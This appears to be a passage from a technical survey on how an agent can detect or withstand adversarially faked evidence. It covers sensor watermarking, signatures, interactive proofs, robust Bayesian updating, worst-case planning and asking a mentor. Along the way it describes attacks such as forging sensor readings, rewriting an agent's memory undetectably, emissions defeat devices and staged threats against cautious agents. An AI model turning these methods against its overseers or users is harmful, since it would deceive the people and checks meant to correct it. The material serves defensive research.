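More generally, to verify an average to within a gap $g$, the auditor has to evaluate a number of answers proportional to $1/g$ with the company's help, or $1/g^2$ without it. Couteau and colleagues prove that even with this help, she still has to collect about $1/g^2$ requests from a source she trusts, unless the average is close to 0% or 100%. If the company supplied the requests, it could inflate the average by picking easy ones, even while grading every answer honestly.

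An agent can test its own sensors in a similar way. Suppose it controls a heater and knows how the room responds. A compromised thermometer with access to the heater's intended setting can report plausible temperatures, including random fluctuations of the right size, without measuring anything. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proposes that the agent add small, secret random changes to its own actions. The agent can then check whether the reported temperature responds to those changes, as the true temperature would.

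The agent can distinguish real readings from fake ones with two tests. Suppose ordinary fluctuations have a variance of 1 and the nudges add another 1. After the agent accounts for its planned heater settings, the remaining variance should be 2. It should fall to 1 once the agent also subtracts the effect of the nudges. A thermometer that reports fake readings can pass the first test if its fake fluctuations have a variance of 2. But those readings don't contain the nudges, so subtracting the effect of the nudges raises the variance to 3. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) applies this method to working out which car in view is using which communication address.

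As *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) explains, the agent can announce that it is adding nudges and even publish their statistics, but it must keep the value of each nudge secret. The method also relies on ordinary noise, because without it an adversary who controlled the thermometer could calculate each nudge from the true temperature and include it in the false readings.

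### Evidence that takes too much computation to forge

Some evidence is easy to produce honestly but extremely hard to forge. A digital signature, for example, is a number that the holder of a secret key calculates from a message. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but if the scheme is sound, nobody without the secret key can calculate it in a feasible time.

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The sender publishes a scrambled version of a message, which hides the message until the sender chooses to reveal it and prevents the sender from revealing a different one. The company in the audit could commit to its 400 grades before the auditor reveals which ones she will check. A prosecutor who committed to a list of forensic tests in advance couldn't later omit one and claim it was never on the list.

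A valid signature shows that somebody used the key on exactly this message, but not that the message is true or recent, or that the key's owner signed it. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an adversary has stolen an inspector's key and a 2% chance that the inspector would lie. The signed report can then multiply the odds that its claim is true by at most about 48. Protecting the key perfectly would raise that limit only to 50. A camera that signs its pictures will also sign a picture of a screen showing a scene that never happened.

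The mathematics behind a scheme can fail too. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security relies on, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had been there from the start. The companies named no algorithms. They said that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies have brought forward the move of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

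If the weaknesses extend to signatures, anyone who finds them could forge signed documents, including backdated ones. An agent's estimate of $a$ should therefore include the chance that an adversary has secretly broken the scheme.

Some interactive proofs need no assumption about what is hard to compute. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes the participants as a trusted verifier with limited computing power and a more powerful, untrusted prover. Suppose a seller claims that its data are very different from random noise, and a buyer has a trusted way to draw a few records from them. The buyer secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to show the seller a real record or one she generated at random, then asks which it is. If the claim is true, the seller can nearly always tell. If the data are just noise, even a seller with unlimited computing power can only guess, and has about a one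 in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements for such a protocol. If the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it at least two times in three. If the claim is false, the verifier accepts it at most one time in three, whatever the prover does. Repetition makes both kinds of error rare. A verifier that runs the protocol 101 times and goes by the majority accepts a false claim less than once in 1,000 attempts.

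Canonne and colleagues prove that a buyer needs only a fixed number of her own samples to verify that data are far from evenly spread, however many kinds of record there are. Verifying the opposite claim, that all $k$ kinds are equally common, takes at least about $\sqrt{k}$ samples, or about 1,000 for a million kinds. The seller's answers can't replace samples here, because the buyer could work out for herself everything an honest seller would say. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) applies the approach to machine learning, where a verifier can sometimes check an untrusted learner's result more easily than it could do the learning itself.

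All these guarantees assume that the agent's computer works. Some security protocols need to test whether a number supplied by an adversary is prime. Each round of a standard test catches a number that isn't prime with probability at least 3/4, so 64 rounds miss it with probability at most $2^{-128}$. But Gunn and colleagues point out that a cosmic ray could flip a bit in the program's memory and make it accept every number. They estimate a $2.6\times10^{-13}$ chance of this happening within a month, which limits the likelihood ratio to about 4 trillion, however many rounds the agent runs. Error-correcting memory removes most of this risk.

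### Deceived sensors

Protecting a sensor's messages doesn't help if the adversary manipulates what the sensor measures. Perez-Richet and Skreta mention the artist Simon Weckert, who walked along a Berlin street with a cart full of phones and made Google Maps show a traffic jam. Signatures on the phones' messages would have made no difference, because the phones were real and were moving slowly. They only looked as if they belonged to many drivers. A roadside camera under separate control could have exposed the trick.

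Perez-Richet and Skreta's main example is the defeat device, software that lowers a car's emissions during a regulator's test. The regulator's instruments measure the exhaust correctly, but the car emits more on the road. Since the software has to recognise a test, the regulator could make cheating harder by measuring cars at random moments in ordinary traffic.

Secret nudges offer less protection when the adversary changes what a sensor measures. If someone holds a candle under the agent's thermometer, the readings are too high but still rise and fall with the heater. The agent can notice the problem only if it knows, for instance, that such a hot room should lose heat faster. If there were a second thermometer across the room, the adversary would need a second candle and would have to keep the two sets of readings consistent.

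### An agent whose memory can be rewritten

An agent knows its past only through its memory, which is also part of the physical world. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that someone had rewritten its memory.

An agent can sometimes detect a forged memory. If the memory records the agent's observations and actions, the agent can work out what it would have done after each observation and compare this with the recorded action. A mismatch proves that the record is false, so a forger has to predict the agent's behaviour to avoid detection.

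An adversary can avoid predicting the agent's actions by using ones the agent really took. It might let the agent act for ten steps, erase the last five, change the last remaining observation, and let the agent continue from there. Every recorded action is still the one the agent would choose, so checking the actions won't reveal the tampering, however often the adversary does this. A reliable clock would expose it, because the record would be too short for the time that had passed.

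When the agent has such a clock, its chances of detecting tampering depend on its goal. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an adversary can rewrite the memory of a reward-seeking or prediction-seeking agent any number of times without leaving a mismatch, because these agents can settle into behaviour that the adversary can calculate. For example, the adversary could let a prediction-seeking agent observe only 0s until its behaviour becomes predictable, then replace its whole memory with the history it would have had in a world of 1s, and switch between the two histories at every step. An agent that seeks knowledge never becomes predictable in this way, so the adversary can rewrite its memory only a finite number of times before a mismatch appears.

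Encrypting the record helps only if the agent can control what goes into its memory, and in many environments it can't. An adversary who can read the memory may also find the key there.

Orseau and Ring also prove that when an adversary controls an agent's memory, acting at random can be better than following any fixed rule. Suppose an agent has to open one of two doors every day, and the adversary resets its memory to the same state each night. From the third day on, the adversary puts a prize behind whichever door the agent didn't open on the second day. A deterministic agent always makes the same choice from the same memory, so it keeps opening the door it opened on the second day and never gets the prize. An agent that tosses a coin gets it half the time. Greater intelligence doesn't help the deterministic agent, because it has no record of having failed.

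The coin must be out of the adversary's reach. If the agent uses a random number generator whose seed is stored in memory, the nightly reset restores the seed too, and the agent opens the same door every day. Acting at random also makes a false record harder to detect, because the agent can no longer work out exactly what it would have done. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could verify its past.

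An agent that knows its memory may be false has to consider how readily each possible world would produce the memory it now has. Orseau and Ring propose adding up, for each world $q$ with prior weight $w_q$, the weights $\gamma_t$ of all the steps at which that world would give the agent memory $m$:

$$P(m)=\sum_q w_q\sum_{t\,:\,q\text{ produces }m\text{ at step }t}\gamma_t$$

The weights add up to 1 and favour earlier steps, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With these weights, an ordinary world that produces the agent's present memory only at step 5 gives that memory a probability of 1/32. A world that resets the agent to this memory at every step gives it a probability of 1. If the two worlds have equal prior probability, the agent should think the resetting world is 32 times as likely as the ordinary one.

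Other weights would give different odds, and nothing in the agent's memory can show which are right. An agent that may be one of many simulated copies has a similar problem, because everything it knows is consistent with its being in any of several places in the world. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

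## Ways of updating that limit an adversary's influence

When some faked evidence is bound to get through, an agent's protection depends on how it updates. It can reason about the adversary, limit how far any observation moves it, plan for the worst case, or ask for help when it is unsure. Each method works only while the adversary stays within certain limits, and an adversary who knows the method can look for a way around it.

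### Including the adversary in the likelihoods

A naive agent becomes informed by working out how the adversary would change the evidence. Suppose 10% of programs are malware, and a certain instruction appears in 90% of malware and 20% of harmless programs. A program without the instruction has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8 for malware, so a naive scanner gives it a 1.4% probability of being malware. If malware writers remove the instruction half the time, 55% of malware lacks it. The true ratio is then 0.55/0.8, which gives a probability of 7%.

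Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, built a defence of this kind for programs described by 76 yes-or-no features. If $x'$ is the program that the defender sees and $x$ is what it may have been before an attack, the probability of type $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x')=\sum_x P(y\mid x)\,P(x\mid x')$$

The defence estimates the last factor by drawing ordinary programs at random, simulating what an attacker would do to each, and keeping the ones that end up resembling $x'$. The attacker's goals and knowledge are uncertain, so the defence draws those at random too.

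The classifier had to tell three types of malware from harmless programs. It was right 68% of the time on unaltered programs and 52% when an attacker could change one feature. The defence raised this to 66%. With a cruder defence, which treated every program one change away as an equally likely original, accuracy stayed at 52%, so the benefit came from modelling the attacker's choices. But the researchers centred the defender's beliefs about the attacker on the attacker's true values, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence works when those beliefs are badly wrong.

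*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes the adversary as a random channel that turns true inputs into altered ones. The agent can infer what the true input probably was when an input arrives, or it can train in advance on inputs altered by the channel. The table shows how often image classifiers recognised handwritten digits, with and without a strong attack.

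| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Standard training against one fixed attack | 87% | 14% |
| Training against one attack with random variation | 96% | 67% |
| Training against a mixture of random attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Reasoning backwards from each input | 89% | 81% |

Adding random variation to a single attack, to represent uncertainty about the adversary, raised accuracy under attack from 14% to 67%. Reasoning backwards did best under attack but worse on clean images. It also requires the agent to keep all its training data and to calculate how probable each alteration is, which is impossible for many realistic attacks. Naveiro and colleagues note that these defences cover inputs altered at prediction time, and that nobody has yet extended them to poisoned training data.

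An agent can also learn about its adversary as it goes. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) models a traveller who crosses a grid of 36 junctions, paying for each road and collecting a reward at each new junction. At every turn, an opponent can cut one neighbouring reward by 30%. The traveller doesn't know whether the opponent targets the best junction or the second best, expecting her to avoid the best. When a reward is lower than she expected, she estimates how likely sabotage is and which kind of opponent would have done it.

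In the simulations, the agent earned about 70 points on average with no opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Modelling an opponent raised her score by about 5 points when he existed and lowered it by nearly 5 when he didn't. She should therefore model one only if she thinks there is at least about an even chance that he exists. Even when he does, modelling him recovers only a small part of what he takes, because knowing that he is cutting rewards doesn't restore them.

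An adversary can respond by behaving in ways the agent's model leaves out. It can also make the agent doubt true evidence. In the earlier example, a surprising event has a prior probability of 0.05, and honest sources falsely report it one time in 100. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that an adversary would fake a report, a report has a likelihood ratio of about 50 and raises the probability to 0.73. Someone who wants to hide the event could release a few clumsy forgeries about other matters. If these raise the agent's estimate of faking to 20%, the ratio falls to 4.8 and the true report raises the probability only to 0.20. An informed agent would allow for forgeries meant to be found, but that makes its model of the adversary more complicated and gives it more ways to be wrong.

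### Limiting the effect of extreme readings

An agent can protect itself without knowing who the adversary is by using likelihoods that give more probability to bad data. Suppose an agent's prior for a quantity is a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and it receives a false reading of 10. If it assumes that reading errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, its estimate moves to 5. The estimate moves this far because a normal distribution makes large errors so improbable that the agent accepts an extreme value rather than attribute the whole reading to error.

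A heavy-tailed likelihood makes large errors less surprising. One common choice is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scaled to a standard deviation of 1, it gives a reading $x$ a likelihood proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\left(1+(x-\theta)^2\right)^2}$$

when the true value is $\theta$. In the normal model, a reading at distance $d$ from $\theta$ pulls on the estimate with a strength of $d$ (the slope of the log-likelihood), so the pull keeps growing. Here the strength is $4d/(1+d^2)$, which peaks at $d=1$ and then fades. The false reading of 10 moves the estimate only to 0.42.

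With a contamination model, the agent instead assumes that some readings are worthless. It might give each reading a 5% chance of being corrupt, in which case the reading could be anything from −50 to 50. The agent then concludes that a reading of 10 is almost certainly corrupt and keeps its estimate at 0.

| False readings | Estimate, normal errors | Estimate, heavy-tailed errors | Estimate, 5% contamination |
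|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One reading of 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| One reading of 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Five readings of 10 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Six readings of 10 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| Seven readings of 10 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |

An adversary who knows the agent's model will avoid extreme readings. Against the heavy-tailed model, the most damaging single false reading is about 3, which moves the estimate by about 1.5. Against the contamination model, it is about 4, which moves the estimate by about 1.8.

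The protection fails when several false readings agree. Both models assume that errors are independent, so six or seven identical mistakes seem less likely than an unusual true value. Beyond that point, the heavy-tailed agent is more credulous than the normal one. To resist, the agent would have to allow for the possibility that one adversary controls all the readings, which limits how much their agreement can persuade it. These models also slow learning from honest readings. If the quantity really is 10, the agent with heavy-tailed errors needs six good readings before it believes so.

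### Treating a large dataset as a smaller one

Limiting extreme readings doesn't help against an adversary that shifts many records slightly, which is most dangerous when the dataset is large. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose that the agent should not assume that it has seen exactly the data its model describes, only something close to them. The result is a coarsened posterior. They measure closeness by relative entropy (another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For this measure, the agent can get almost the same result by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, which statisticians call tempering. If $n$ is the number of observations and $\alpha$ reflects how much corruption the agent tolerates, the data count as only

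$$\alpha_n=\frac{1}{1/n+1/\alpha}$$

observations. This number never exceeds $\alpha$, however much data the agent collects.

In Miller and Dunson's example, an experimenter gives a coin a prior probability of one half of being fair. She expects corruption to shift the share of heads by up to about 0.02, which corresponds to $\alpha=1/(2\times0.02^2)=1{,}250$. Suppose the coin is fair but corruption raises the share of heads to 51%. After 100,000 flips, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million. Under the tempered posterior, the flips count as about 1,235, and the probability is 96%. If the share of heads is 56%, well outside the tolerance, even the tempered posterior probability is only 0.4%.

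The method also helps against the earlier attacker who deletes the highest 1% of a million readings and so shifts the average by 27 posterior standard deviations. If the agent sets its tolerance to a shift of this size, the million readings count as about 2,700, which widens the posterior so that the same shift is 1.4 standard deviations. The estimate is still wrong, but the agent is no longer confident in the wrong range.

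In return, the agent gives up learning anything finer than its tolerance. If the evidence is less corrupted than it feared, it remains needlessly uncertain. Tempering also weakens every record equally, so one enormous false reading can still move a normal model's estimate a long way. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Lai et al., 2026) reports that coarsening works well in many situations but can fail in simple ones. It also reports that coarsening has no formal guarantee of a correct result, and that choosing the tolerance can mean running a slow calculation dozens of times.

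Gallego and colleagues object that robust methods of this kind don't model the adversary and therefore perform poorly against one. The objection is strongest when the corruption targets a particular decision, because an adversary can push all the error the method tolerates in whichever direction helps it, whereas accidental errors partly cancel out.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent that can't settle on one prior can use a set of them. A maximin agent calculates each action's expected outcome under the prior in the set that is worst for that action, then picks the action with the best result. Suppose the judge knows only that between 10% and 30% of defendants are guilty. When the prosecutor's investigation points to guilt, the probability of guilt is between 0.21 and 0.5. A conviction might be right only 21% of the time, while an acquittal is right at least half the time, so she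 acquits. Across all defendants, she is right at least 70% of the time wherever the true rate lies in her range, while the earlier judge who trusted a prior of 0.3 could be right as little as 61% of the time.

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning built on this rule. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world precisely and leave the rest open. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected payoff is at least what it calculated for the worst case, so it doesn't need a hypothesis that describes the adversary exactly.

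In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy says that averaging over the set would not achieve the same thing, because it turns the agent back into an ordinary Bayesian. She gives the example of a sequence whose even bits follow a rule and whose odd bits do something that none of the agent's hypotheses describe. The odd bits can then stop a Bayesian from learning the rule for the even bits.

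An adversary who controls the odd bits can deliberately make an agent favour a hypothesis that is wrong about the even bits. Suppose the even bits are 1 with probability 0.6. Hypothesis A says that every bit is 1 with probability 0.6. Hypothesis B says that the even bits are 1 with probability 0.5 and the odd bits with probability 0.4. If the adversary makes every odd bit 0, each one multiplies B's probability relative to A's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, while each even bit typically lowers it by only 2%. After 30 pairs, an agent that began with A and B equally likely typically favours B by about 100,000 to 1. If A and B were instead sets of distributions that fixed the probabilities of the even bits but allowed anything on the odd bits, the odd bits would not favour either one.

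The guarantee protects the agent only if the set contains the truth. But if the set is too large, the worst case is so bad that the guarantee is of little use. For example, a judge who thinks any rate of guilt is possible and trusts no test can guarantee being right only half the time, by tossing a coin.

### Evidence designed to exploit caution

A maximin agent can make a plan and then abandon it when the evidence arrives. Suppose the judge whose prior probability of guilt ranges from 10% to 30% expects a result from the forensic test described earlier. Following the test guarantees that she is right in 80% of cases, while always acquitting guarantees only 70%, so she plans to follow it. The test comes back positive, and the probability of guilt is now between 0.31 and 0.63. If she compares the worst cases again, a conviction has at least a 31% chance of being right and an acquittal at least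 37%. She therefore acquits and loses the benefit of the test.

*Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2019) shows how a sender can exploit a receiver like this by deliberately leaving it unclear which of several experiments produced the result. The sender can often gain more this way than Bayesian persuasion allows, even if the receiver knows the true prior.

Suppose the judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and can now also order a retrial. She values a correct verdict at 1, a wrong verdict at 0 and a retrial at 0.6. Without evidence, she acquits and expects a value of 0.7. A lawyer who is paid by the day wants a retrial. With an ordinary experiment, he can get one at most 75% of the time. To reach 75%, he designs the experiment so that her belief in guilt rises to 0.4 in those cases and falls to 0 in the rest.

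He can do better with a test that reports "red" or "blue". In one version red means guilty and blue means innocent, and in the other the colours are reversed. He doesn't tell her which version he used, and she has no probabilities for the two versions. Whatever colour she sees, the defendant may be certainly guilty or certainly innocent, so either verdict has a worst case of 0. She therefore orders a retrial every time and gets 0.6, which is less than if she had never looked at the test.

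She would be safe if she kept to a plan made in advance. Always acquitting guarantees 0.7 under both versions, and no other plan guarantees more. Infra-Bayesianism uses an update rule that keeps later choices in line with the original plan. Kosoy notes that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule. An agent that updates this way can always plan to ignore the evidence, so ambiguous evidence cannot lower what it can guarantee, provided it considered such evidence when it made the plan.

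### When an adversary misreports what the agent sees

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case planning to an agent that acts over many steps. At each step an adversary sees the true state of the world and tells the agent that it is in a similar state. The agent chooses a policy that does as well as possible against the most damaging reports.

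In some of these games, there is provably no single policy that is best for every set of starting probabilities, even if the agent can remember everything it has seen. An agent that plans for the worst reports therefore still needs a good prior over where it starts.

The researchers tested their method on 12 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*. With the default settings, the agent could play perfectly without looking at the screen, so false reports had no effect. They then started the agent in one of two situations that looked almost alike. The game's value to the agent was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 when both sides could use their memory and 0.759 when neither could. Memory helped the agent notice when the reports were inconsistent with each other.

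Memory can also help the adversary more than the agent. In a small game the researchers constructed, the agent's expected payoff fell from 0.25 to 0 when both sides could remember. Exact solutions also take a lot of computing time. In the researchers' random test games, every two extra steps multiplied it by 20 to 30.

### Asking when the leading models disagree

An agent can also ask someone who knows more. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent that learns to act like a human demonstrator by keeping a posterior over models of what the demonstrator would do. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If three leading models give "approve" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and "reject" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5,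 the agent approves with probability 0.5, rejects with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

A model counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If the correct model has prior weight $w$, the chance that it ever drops out of the leading group is at most $\alpha/w$, by the same argument as Ville's inequality. If $w$ is 1/1,000 and $\alpha$ is 1/100,000, this chance is at most 1%. While the correct model stays in the group, the agent is never more likely to take a given action by itself than the demonstrator is to take it.

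In a simulation, the agent learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients, starting with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times while handling about 12,000 requests, and no client left. The general guarantee is far weaker. The agent must ask less and less often, but the upper bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about $2\times10^{50}$ for this example.

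Another theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of a disaster that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. It requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. An adversary breaks this condition if it can tell when the demonstrator is absent and waits until then to act.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine asking a mentor for help with worst-case planning for an agent that pursues rewards. The agent takes its most probable models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95% of its posterior, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It hands control to the mentor with some probability when, according to a model drawn at random from its posterior, the mentor could do much better. Like the earlier agent Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and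 hardly ever asks. If it is pessimistic enough, there is also a high probability that it never causes any event of a chosen kind before the mentor has, even if its designers never described that event.

Pessimism requires an intractable calculation and makes an agent more vulnerable to threats. In the earlier example of an empty threat, an adversary needed a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 million to make an agent obey if the agent initially gave punishment a one-in-a-million probability. A 95% pessimistic agent takes punishment into account once its probability reaches 5%, which requires a ratio of only about 55,000. If the agent naively doubles its odds of punishment after each staged warning, the adversary needs 16 warnings instead of 22.

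Making the agent less pessimistic would expose it to rare betrayals. In the dishonest supplier example, the true hypothesis had a prior weight of about one in a billion, so even a 95% pessimistic agent ignores it. To include that hypothesis, the agent would have to consider models covering all but a billionth of its posterior, and it would then obey the threat before seeing any warning.

The mentor can show the agent that a threat is empty by disobeying it. Under one of Cohen and Hutter's rules for when to ask the mentor, an agent that believes the mentor would disobey hands over control about a third of the time. A single reward after the mentor disobeys then rules the threat out, as it would under the dogmatic prior. But the agent now relies on the mentor to know which threats are empty, and an adversary can mislead the mentor too.

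Both methods of asking also assume that the correct model is among the candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic, because no computational model will match a human demonstrator exactly. If an adversary does something that none of the candidates describes, they may all give the same wrong answer, and without disagreement the agent will see no reason to ask.
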